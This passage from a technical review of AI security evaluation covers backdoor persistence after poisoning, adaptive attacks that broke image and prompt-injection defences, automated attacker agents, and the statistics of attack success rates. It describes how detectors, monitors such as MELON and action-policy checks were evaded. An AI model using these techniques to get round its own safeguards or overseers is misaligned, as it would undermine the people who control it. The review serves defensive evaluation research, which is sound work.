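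Survival also increased with model size. After all post-training, it averaged 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7% for the three sizes. Every model had trained on the same amount of text with the same poisoning rate, so neither the number nor the share of poisoned documents can explain the increase. The middle figure is imprecise, since its three runs ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, but the smallest and largest models differ by far more than chance variation between runs would likely produce. The researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that they could not test this.

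Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The test had only 20 held-out comparisons for each pair of companies, so estimates of the small remaining effects are imprecise, but the decline with model size is clear.

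The two experiments differ in the planted behaviour, the range of model sizes and the post-training, and only one used a trigger. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them reversed the trend. Until someone does, a tester cannot confidently predict from small models even whether a larger model would keep more or less of the planted behaviour.

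## Making the simulated attack strong enough

Forecasts for larger models start from attack success rates on smaller ones, and those rates depend on how well the researchers attacked. A defence that cuts an attack's success rate from 90% to 5% may have removed most of the model's weaknesses, or it may only have made them harder for that attack to find. Testers need a better attack to tell which has happened.

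Developers can easily mislead themselves because they know the existing attacks while they build the defence. A filter trained on a static attack set, a fixed collection of known attacks, may learn the wording that those attacks share. It then blocks the whole set but misses an attack with the same purpose in different words. An adaptive attack avoids this problem because the tester designs it after studying the defence. Carlini and colleagues consider adaptive attacks the most important part of any paper that proposes a defence, and they see no justification for testing against an attacker who does not know that the defence exists.

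### One adaptive evaluation, step by step

Most attacks on image classifiers follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the image raises the loss fastest. The attack repeats the step

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · g)

where xᵢ is the current image, g is the gradient scaled to a standard length and α is the step size. If the step goes outside the attacker's budget, Proj moves the image back inside. The loss normally measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, but a tester can put another quantity in its place. Choosing this objective is the core of most adaptive attacks.

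Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, recorded how they broke thirteen published defences, including the attempts that failed. One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd* (2019), detects altered images by adding random noise to them. Its developers assumed that noise changes the classifier's scores much more for an altered image than for an ordinary one. Let z_y(x) be the score of the predicted class y and zᵢ(x) the score of another class i. The defence computes

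s = E[zᵢ(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ)] + [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)]

where E is the average over random noise δ, and rejects the image if s is above a threshold for any class i.

The researchers first worked out why the defence caught existing attacks. An attack that maximises the loss makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong class, so the last bracket is large. An attack that searches for the smallest damaging change stops just after the classifier changes its answer. Noise then often changes the answer again, which makes the average large. To evade the defence, an altered image would have to resist noise about as well as an ordinary image does, and the classifier would have to label it with ordinary confidence.

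To do this, they took an unaltered image x_t from another class and searched for a permitted altered version x′ of x that minimised ‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖², the squared distance between the two images' lists of scores. The defence's developers had reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the defence detected only 17% of the altered images with one source of noise and 10% with ten.

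The team then strengthened the search by averaging the new objective over many noisy copies of the image at each step. Detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the defence rejects ordinary images. The original developers had also averaged over noise, but with the usual objective, and their attack rarely succeeded. Extra computation could not help them much because their search was maximising the wrong quantity. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in many of the evaluations they examined, where even a search that found the highest value of its objective could have failed as an attack.

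### Gradient masking

A search can also fail when its objective is right. Suppose that brightening one pixel steadily raises the loss until the classifier makes an error, and that a defence rounds the loss to the nearest whole number. The rounded loss is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and the attack leaves the pixel unchanged, even though brightening it far enough would still cause the error. Researchers use the term *gradient masking* for a defence that hides the gradient an attack needs to find a damaging change but doesn't stop the change from working. A tester can get around it by estimating the slope from the loss at points further apart.

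k-Winners-Take-All, one of the defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied, masks gradients on purpose. It keeps only the largest outputs in each layer of a neural network (the top 10% in the version they tested) and sets the others to zero. Even a tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss consists of small plateaus with sudden jumps between them. The gradient reflects only the plateau that the current image is on, not the jumps.

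The developers had reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% on CIFAR-10 for a network that combined this defence with adversarial training, when each colour value could change by up to 8 levels. Tramèr and colleagues first ran an ordinary gradient attack for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find errors only by chance. They then estimated the average slope around the image from 20,000 randomly altered copies at each of 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. Robust accuracy fell to 0.16%, so adversarial training was less effective with the defence than without it.

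The developers had also run a transfer attack, which creates altered images on a separately trained copy of the network and tries them on the defended one. This avoids the masked gradients, but two networks with the same design can differ greatly internally. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr and colleagues, so they usually cannot refute a claimed robust accuracy of 50% or lower.

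Masking can also be accidental. Another of the thirteen defences applied the function log(exp(y)) to its outputs. Mathematically this returns y unchanged, but on a computer it made the gradients unstable. When the researchers removed the function, their attack broke the defence.

### Checks that expose a failed search

Some results are impossible if an attack works properly, so a tester who gets one can tell that the search is faulty without knowing the right answer. Carlini and colleagues collected checks for such results from evaluations that had gone wrong.

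| What the tester should find | Reason |
|---|---|
| Doubling the number of search steps produces no more errors | A search that is still finding new errors has not finished |
| Many steps succeed at least as often as one | A longer search can do everything a single step can |
| A larger budget never lowers the success rate | The larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does |
| An attack with no budget succeeds on every input | The attacker could simply swap the image for one of another class |
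| An attacker with full knowledge does at least as well as one with less | The better-informed attacker can ignore the extra knowledge |
| The attack succeeds once the tester removes the defence | An attack that cannot break an undefended model is no test of a defended one |

Simple arithmetic can show that some claims of robustness are wrong. If an attacker may change every colour value by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, they can turn any image into the same solid grey. No classifier can then do better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy with ten equally common classes. If a paper reports higher accuracy against changes this large, its simulated attack is broken.

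The standard test for gradient masking is to check whether an attack that uses only the classifier's answers succeeds on images where a gradient attack fails, which should rarely happen. The tester needs to compare the attacks image by image, because averages can hide the problem. If one attack fools a classifier on images 1 to 50 out of 100 and another fools it on images 26 to 75, each leaves an accuracy of 50%. But the attacker can choose the better attack for each image, so the robust accuracy is at most 25%.

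The number of steps needed depends on the attack. For common image tests, Carlini and colleagues expect gradient attacks to finish within 100 to 1,000 steps, while attacks that use only the model's answers may need over 100,000 queries. They say hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. They also warn against treating the checks as proof that a defence does or doesn't work. Some completely ineffective defences probably pass them all, and some of the strongest known defences fail at least one.

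### Thirteen defences and a standard suite

By 2020, many researchers had taken this advice. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences whose developers tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Almost all of the developers had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues still broke every defence, reducing most to the accuracy of an undefended model. They offered their results to the developers, and every team accepted that the attacks worked except one, which did not reply.

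Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, so the fact that they broke all thirteen does not estimate the failure rate across the field. The developers' mistakes are more informative. Developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Many of their attacks were also more complicated than necessary, which made failures hard to diagnose. The successful attacks were simpler and used only well-known techniques, but no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

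Other researchers tried to standardise the attack instead. In 2020, Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that RobustBench uses for its rankings. It needs no tuning and counts an image as an error if any of the four attacks succeeds. Three of them use gradients, and the fourth is a random search that needs only the classifier's outputs, so it can expose some gradient masking. RobustBench excludes defences that would interfere with the attacks in obvious ways, such as those with random outputs.

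A fixed suite of attacks can prove that a model is weak, expose careless evaluations with little effort, and give every model the same minimum test. It cannot certify that a model is strong, because a standard run can miss many errors, as RobustBench's maintainers found when they restarted the random search. Rankings are reliable only if the suite attacks every model about equally well, which becomes less likely once developers design models to resist it. Carlini and colleagues warn of the same effect when developers test a model with the attack they used to train it.

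### Twelve defences for language models

In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks on language models are harder to define, search for and evaluate than attacks on image classifiers. A pixel can change by a tiny amount, but text changes one whole token at a time, so gradients, which had been testers' best search method, are a poor guide. Testers also have no formula for "harmful output" that a search could maximise. Researchers rarely limit what an attacker may write, so testers can't plot success against the size of the change, though they can still plot it against the number of attempts. Companies update closed models without notice, which makes results hard to repeat. Rando and colleagues point out that the strongest attacks once came from algorithms but now often come from human experts.

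*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested twelve defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by the user to get round the model's own safeguards), using attacks adapted to the defences. Most of the original evaluations had used static attack sets or general-purpose attacks with little computing power, and had reported attack success rates near zero.

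The researchers used four kinds of search. In each, the attacker repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored the results, kept the promising ones and updated its approach. The first search followed gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to adjust an attacking language model so that successful texts became more likely, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each case. The third was an evolutionary search, in which a language model rewrote the best candidates so far. The fourth relied on people. For each defence, the researchers picked the searches they thought most likely to work.

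| How the defence works | Success rate of the strongest automated attack |
|---|---|
| Adds protective instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers and StruQ: 100%; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| Relies on a check hidden from the attacker | MELON: 95%; Data Sentinel: over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

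Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Information about the defence made the evolutionary search more successful against MELON, which runs the agent a second time with a neutral request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the same tool call appears in both runs. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about this design and 95% of the time with it.

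The figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally tested each defence on its own benchmark and did not run every search on every defence. The attacks on detectors also used the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. But the researchers checked by hand that the successful attacks had not exploited errors in the scoring, and these differences are far too small to explain the gap between 1% and 95%.

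In the human search, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and together beat all 40 challenges. On a selected subset, the evolutionary search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people in 100%, so the automated search missed attacks that existed. The human figure counts a case as a success if any one person succeeded, so it does not show that a typical person outperformed the algorithm.

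### Are unlimited attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, and Carlini and colleagues go as far as an "infinitely thorough" adversary who spends whatever time the best attack takes. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence works, not how much computation it takes to break, even though real criminals have budgets and may give up on an expensive target. If a defence survives only because the simulated attacker is weak, the result measures the attacker's limits, and computing power is easy to rent. They accept that a defence may rely on attacks requiring too much computation, as encryption does. But breaking good encryption would take more computation than any current technology can deliver, so a defence that fails after 24 hours on a cluster of graphics processors does not offer comparable protection.

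The reply is convincing when developers claim that a defence stops prompt injection. But a company that wants to know how many successful attacks to expect also needs to know what resources those attacks require. Later evidence weakens the objection even for such a company, because attacks that required few resources exposed weaknesses in several defences.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who does not know which defence an agent uses and sees only how often an injection works. A language model uses the results of earlier injections to write a new one, with only six tries for each goal. The table gives success rates against agents running on GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model.

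| Defence | Static attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The success rate also depends on the model being defended. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack on PIGuard succeeded only 4.6% of the time. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases even without a defence, so every defence tested on that model with that attack would look nearly perfect. A tester who didn't also run the attack without the defence would mistake the model's own resistance for the defence's effect.

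In some tests the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Under the sanity checks, this would normally mean that the search wasn't working properly, but here the cause is a benchmark rule. Ma and colleagues required every new injection to differ from the existing ones that the search started from. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better, so the higher of the two figures is the better estimate of the danger.

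### Defences that restrict an agent's actions

Detectors and training are meant to stop a model from obeying injected instructions. Another approach limits what the model can do, on the assumption that it will sometimes obey. A program outside the model checks each tool call against a policy. If a user asks for a summary of a document, for example, the policy may let the agent read files but not send mail. The attacker must then achieve the goal through permitted actions or get the policy changed, which is harder than rewording a text until a detector accepts it.

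Narisetty, Kore and colleagues pointed out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (June 2026) that researchers had tested these defences mostly on fixed sets of attacks, the same method that had made the earlier defences look strong. They proposed a protocol in which the attacker knows the policy and tries four approaches: optimising the injected text against the policy program, disguising where data came from, persuading the user to approve an action, and leaking information through side effects that the policy does not cover. Testers would report the share of attacks that lead to a harmful action, how much useful work the agent still completes, how often it asks the user for approval, and the extra computation.

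Their first experiment covers a small part of this protocol. They tested one defence, Progent, on an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent lets a language model write and update the policy, and the adaptive attack aimed to make that model approve a harmful action. Each figure is the average success rate over three runs.

| Application | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
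|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop in attack success from 25.8% to 4.2% is good evidence that Progent stops the standard attack. The adaptive attack's 2.6% success rate is much weaker evidence that Progent stops adaptive attacks, since an attacker who knows the defence could have done better with the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the harmful action from the policy model also made the agent less likely to carry it out. Taking the more successful attack for each application gives an average of 4.8%. The office tasks cannot test the defence, because the attack failed there even without it.

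The results varied little between runs, but all three runs used the same eight user tasks per application, so this shows only that the experiment is repeatable. Progent also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Narisetty and colleagues, who build security products on the same principle, describe the result as one small data point and leave a stronger, optimised attack to later work.

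Ma and colleagues provide a somewhat stronger test. Their search reached 7.7% against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 5.1% for the best of four earlier adaptive attacks given the same number of trials. The 7.7% is still far below the 52.4% they reached without a defence. So far, restricting actions has withstood adaptive attacks better than detecting malicious text. But nobody in these experiments attacked Progent with close to the resources Nasr and colleagues used on the other twelve defences.

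### Automating the attacker

Adaptive evaluation takes expert time, and developers who evaluate their own defence have little incentive to break it. Language model agents could do this work instead. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 75 implementations of image defences, 51 from research code and 24 that experts had rewritten as teaching exercises. A defence counted as broken if the attack at least halved the classifier's accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only about 13% of the research code. The best agent on the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 21%.

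That agent often failed before the search began. It got only 31 of the 51 research implementations to run in a usable form and obtained usable gradients for 22. No agent broke any of the 16 implementations that depended on an old version of one software library. These scores come from models of early 2025 and are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Kurakin, Karande and colleagues used 16 agents at once to search for prompt injections. The agents worked in eight pairs, shared notes and could see the best attempts so far. The researchers tested them on 100 scenarios in which the attacker wants a target agent to make a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request. Because the goal is harmless, the test measures a model's ability to ignore injected instructions separately from its reluctance to do damage.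 The researchers switched off the protections that Google adds outside its models.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack in all 100 scenarios when the attacking agents ran on any of three weaker Gemini models. When the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, with the same limit of 150 attempts, they succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. A tester with only the weaker attackers would have missed these failures and reported a perfect score.

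With all 320 attempts, the share fell further, to 66%. Even 66% is probably too high by the convergence check of Carlini and colleagues, because the search was still finding new weaknesses when it stopped. *AutoPI* (2026), another study of automated prompt injection, recommends stating the number of attempts behind every success rate, because the rate has no clear meaning without it.

Attackers can also learn from one scenario to the next. In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues had agents running on Gemini 4 Argon attack the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with an empty list of known strategies. The target withstood 35% of the scenarios when the list stayed empty, but only 5% when the agents added each successful strategy to the list for reuse in later scenarios. An evaluation that starts afresh on every test case can therefore greatly underestimate an attacker who reuses what worked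 before.

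## What an attack success rate measures

An *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that a judge (a person, program or model) counts as successful. Two rates may differ because one system is weaker, or because the testers counted different things. For example, Kurakin and colleagues obtained two quite different results for the same model by allowing different numbers of attempts.

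### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, asked when it makes sense to compare two attack success rates. They treat each rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, its estimand, and require the estimands to be comparable before the estimates are compared. They draw an analogy to a medical trial, where comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one cannot show which drug is better, however many patients take part.

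Four choices determine the estimand.

| Choice | What the tester must state |
|---|---|
| Goals | Which harmful results the attacker wants, and how often each one comes up |
| Conditions | What the attacker knows and may do, and how the system is set up |
| Success criterion | Which responses really count as harmful |
| Aggregation | How the results of several tries become one result for each goal |

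Let s(R) be 1 if a response R meets the success criterion and 0 if not. With a single try at each goal, the estimand is

α = P[s(R) = 1]

where the probability covers both the random choice of a goal and the randomness in the model's response. With K tries, it is often

α_K = P[s(Rₖ) = 1 for at least one of the K responses]

Researchers use the term "attack success rate" for estimates of both quantities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers frequently define the term ambiguously and often leave the calculation out of the published code.

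One of their cases is a published comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, had a success rate of 89%. The older method, GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, had 31%. For GCG, the researchers generated one response to each harmful request. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight responses under each of 49 settings, 392 in all, and had a program pick the most promising one for the judge. This comes close to asking whether any of the 392 succeeded. If a request has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success is

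1 − (1 − 0.01)³⁹² ≈ 0.98

so a request that the model refuses 99 times in 100 would almost certainly count as a success. The two figures therefore cannot show that Generation Exploitation is the better attack. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the different strings it produces during its search.

### Many tries at the same goal

Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the settings mattered. They sent 100 harmful requests to two sizes of Llama 2 and collected 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings. About 20% of responses succeeded under almost every setting, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is.

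At higher temperatures, the risk was spread differently across requests, which the averages did not show. Many requests became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. A 2% chance of success on each try becomes a 63% chance of at least one success in 49 tries, so the repeated-try rate can rise while the single-try rate stays the same.

Simply repeating the same request is also a strong attack. An earlier study compared 17 jailbreaks, giving each about 50 tries per request. On the smaller Llama 2 model, the best had a success rate of 88%, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent that study's requests to the same model unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature, and succeeded on 83% of them. The comparison is approximate because they used a different judge. Still, anyone who proposes a new attack and allows it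 many tries should first show that it works better than repetition.

Testers cannot calculate an attack's success rate over repeated tries from its single-try rate alone. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of tries on average. If it has a 1% chance on every goal, 100 tries at each goal will succeed at least once on about 63% of the goals. If it always succeeds on one goal in a hundred and never on the others, 100 tries at each will still succeed on only 1% of them.

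Published results for AI agents lie between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures from a newer benchmark. The last column shows what the rate would be if the tries were independent and each had the same chance of success.

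| Model | One try | Several tries | With equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 tries | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 tries | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 tries | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% in 15 tries | 3% |

The equal-chance formula overestimates the attacker's success in every row, and by a wide margin for 100 tries, evidently because some goals were much harder than others. But the single-try rate is also a poor guide if an attacker can send a hundred emails.

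### Errors by the judge

Even with comparable estimands, the judge can distort a comparison. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. For single tries, the expected result is

E[ASR] = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each fail on half of all attacks, and a judge that is right about 80% of each system's responses. The judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, so their measured attack success rates differ. On the first, its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 30%, which gives a measured rate of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60. On the second, the rates are 76% and 16%, which gives 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. A tester who checked only the judge's overall accuracy would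 miss the problem and report a 14-point difference in security that does not exist.

If the tester knows both error rates for each system, solving the formula for α removes the bias:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Both systems then come out at 0.5. To learn the error rates, people have to check a sample of each system's responses by hand, and the corrected figure is only as precise as that sample allows.

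False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose an attack truly succeeds 0.5% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The expected measured rate is then 1.4%, and about two thirds of the recorded successes are false positives. Repeated tries make the distortion worse. If a system never fails but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses at random, the system will appear to fail at least once in 100 tries on about 63% of the goals.

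Real judges err differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study whose developers noticed that both of their judges often marked one of Claude 2.1's safe ways of answering as harmful. They rarely saw this mistake with other models. In the same study, a judge based on fixed rules gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

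Better judging cannot help if the test requests aren't harmful. One collection of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues compared its ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy the collection drew on. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven and was clearly acceptable for two. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the collection's requests "succeeded" without any attack, and much of that may have been ordinary helpfulness.

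### What zero successes can rule out

If an attack has probability p of success on each independent try, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit after n failures is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After 300 failures in a row, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack's success rate is about 1%. An attacker with a 1% chance per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. To show with the same confidence that the chance of any success in 100 tries is below 5%, the tester would need about 5,800 failures in a row.

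The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running on Claude Opus 5 had a success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is 2.3%, and at that rate an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 30 tries. The true rate may be far lower, but 129 scenarios are too few to establish that.

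Researchers sometimes omit the interval when no attack succeeds, although readers need it to judge how high the true rate could be. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) reports the success rate of prompt injections against three versions of a small Llama model. The rate was 4.24% for the original model, with an interval from 2.42% to 6.67%. It fell to 0.91% after one round of further training, with an interval from 0.30% to 2.42%, and to 0.00% after a second round, with no interval reported. The percentages suggest a test with 330 cases, in which case the upper limit after no successes is about 0.9%. The improvement over the original model is clear, but the results don't show whether the second round of training helped.

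All these limits rely on the stationarity assumption that later tries resemble the tested ones. An attacker who learns between tries violates it. Suppose 300 injections from a published collection all fail against an email agent. The 1% limit applies to the next injection from that collection. An attacker who studies the agent's replies and rewrites the text each time may fail 400 times, find a wording that works, and then succeed on nearly every later try. The first 300 tries can't estimate this attacker's chance of success because it changes as the attacker learns.

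Testers can get a valid upper limit on the success rate by counting whole searches instead of single tries. For each search, they start the attacker afresh, let it learn for a fixed number of tries, and record whether it ever succeeds. If 300 searches against independently chosen goals all fail, the chance that this search procedure succeeds is below about 1%. But this takes 300 complete searches, and the limit does not cover an attacker with a better search procedure.

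### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A small test provides more information than its count of failures. A prompt that the model refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful response, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the prompt's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A tester can estimate it by sampling many responses or, for one exact response, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token. In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they tried to predict how high those probabilities would be.

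Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Under fairly general conditions, statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the highest scores will roughly follow a straight line:

log(share of prompts with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The tester fits a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test and extends the line. Suppose the riskiest prompt in a hundred has a probability of 0.01% and the riskiest in a thousand has 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. On a straight line, it falls by another quarter each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The forecast is about 0.6% for the riskiest prompt in 10,000 and 2% for the riskiest in 100,000.

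To test this, Jones and colleagues had a language model write as many as 100,000 prompts asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts, then forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was too low in 72%.

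The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining forecasts were wrong by a factor of more than a thousand on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, because most of these experiments counted only one exact sentence as the harmful response. In a smaller experiment with sampled responses, which is closer to real use, the method correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the highest probability would exceed 50%.

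The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase, and the larger sets came from the same source as the smaller ones. Jones and colleagues describe their simulated attackers as non-adaptive and acknowledge that real ones may adjust their prompts to the model. A company could reasonably use the method to estimate how often a growing number of similar requests will produce a harmful answer, but the method offers little help with an attacker searching for a request unlike any in the test.

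### Agents that read untrusted content

An attack on an AI agent usually counts as successful if the agent takes a particular action, such as making a bank transfer, and a program can check whether it did. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test of this kind. Its agents work with simulated office software, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each security case pairs a user's task with a goal that the attacker pursues through prompt injection. The test has three measures.

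| Measure | What the tester counts |
|---|---|
| Benign utility | Share of the user's tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks |
| Utility under attack | Share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects |
| Targeted attack success rate | Share of security cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal |

Ma and colleagues measured the trade-off between security and utility on DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a recent model that resisted over 90% of static attacks without any defence. Adding the detector PIGuard reduced the success rate of those attacks to 0.0%, but cut the share of user tasks the model completed when it was not under attack from 89.5% to 54.4%. An adaptive attack still succeeded in 8.2% of cases.

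A low attack success rate can also result from incompetence. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often tried to follow the injected instructions but failed to carry them out. If so, a weak agent's attack success rate could rise as its general abilities improve, even if it tries to follow injected instructions no more often than before.

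They judged success with programs that compare the state of the simulated applications before and after the agent acts. They didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. The programs avoid that error, but researchers still have to decide what should count as success. One attacker's goal was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of these, so the recorded success rate was 0% even though some of those runs would have harmed the user.

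The number of cases also makes the results look more precise than they are. AgentDojo has 629 security cases, but they are combinations of only 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. For a success rate of 50%, 629 independent cases would give a 95% interval of about ±4 percentage points. If the outcome depended entirely on the attacker's goal, the test would be only as informative as 27 cases, and the interval would be about ±19 points. The actual interval is somewhere between these two, and the attacker's goal clearly affects the outcome.

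The success rate also depends on details of the attack. A general-purpose injection succeeded in 45.8% of cases against GPT-4o, but in 23.2% when it addressed the user by the wrong name.

### New attacks and repeated tries

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI fixed several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios and then tested an agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that was among the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

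The model, the applications and the method of checking were the same in both tests, and no plausible confidence interval around the 11% would have included 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three applications, although nobody had designed them for those applications.

CAISI also examined five of the attacker's goals separately. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but an average that gives each goal the same weight doesn't show how widely the goals differed in success rate and possible harm. Running a malicious program was easy to achieve and very damaging, since it could enable many other attacks. The file theft rarely succeeded, but a single success would matter far more than many harmless emails.

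When the staff repeated each attack 25 times, the average share that succeeded at least once rose to 80%. If every attempt had had a 57% chance of success for all five goals, that share would have been practically 100%, so at least one goal must have remained hard.

### Two public competitions

Competitions bring in many attackers with different ideas and give them a reason to persist. Gray Swan ran one in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents running on 22 models in 44 scenarios. The models stayed anonymous throughout (Gray Swan, 2025). Participants could attack as the user or through content the agent read. AI systems judged the results first, and human experts from the UK and US government institutes decided appeals.

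About 62,000 of the attempts in the competition succeeded, or 3.4%. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which reports the results, gives an average success rate of 12.7%. The difference may be because the paper calculates rates per user session, and a session may contain several attempts. The average was 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for attacks through content. Participants made every model violate its rules in every kind of behaviour tested, so the rate was 100% when counted by model and kind of behaviour.

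The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and ran them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models violated their rules for 20% to 60% of the behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most came close to 100% when given ten.

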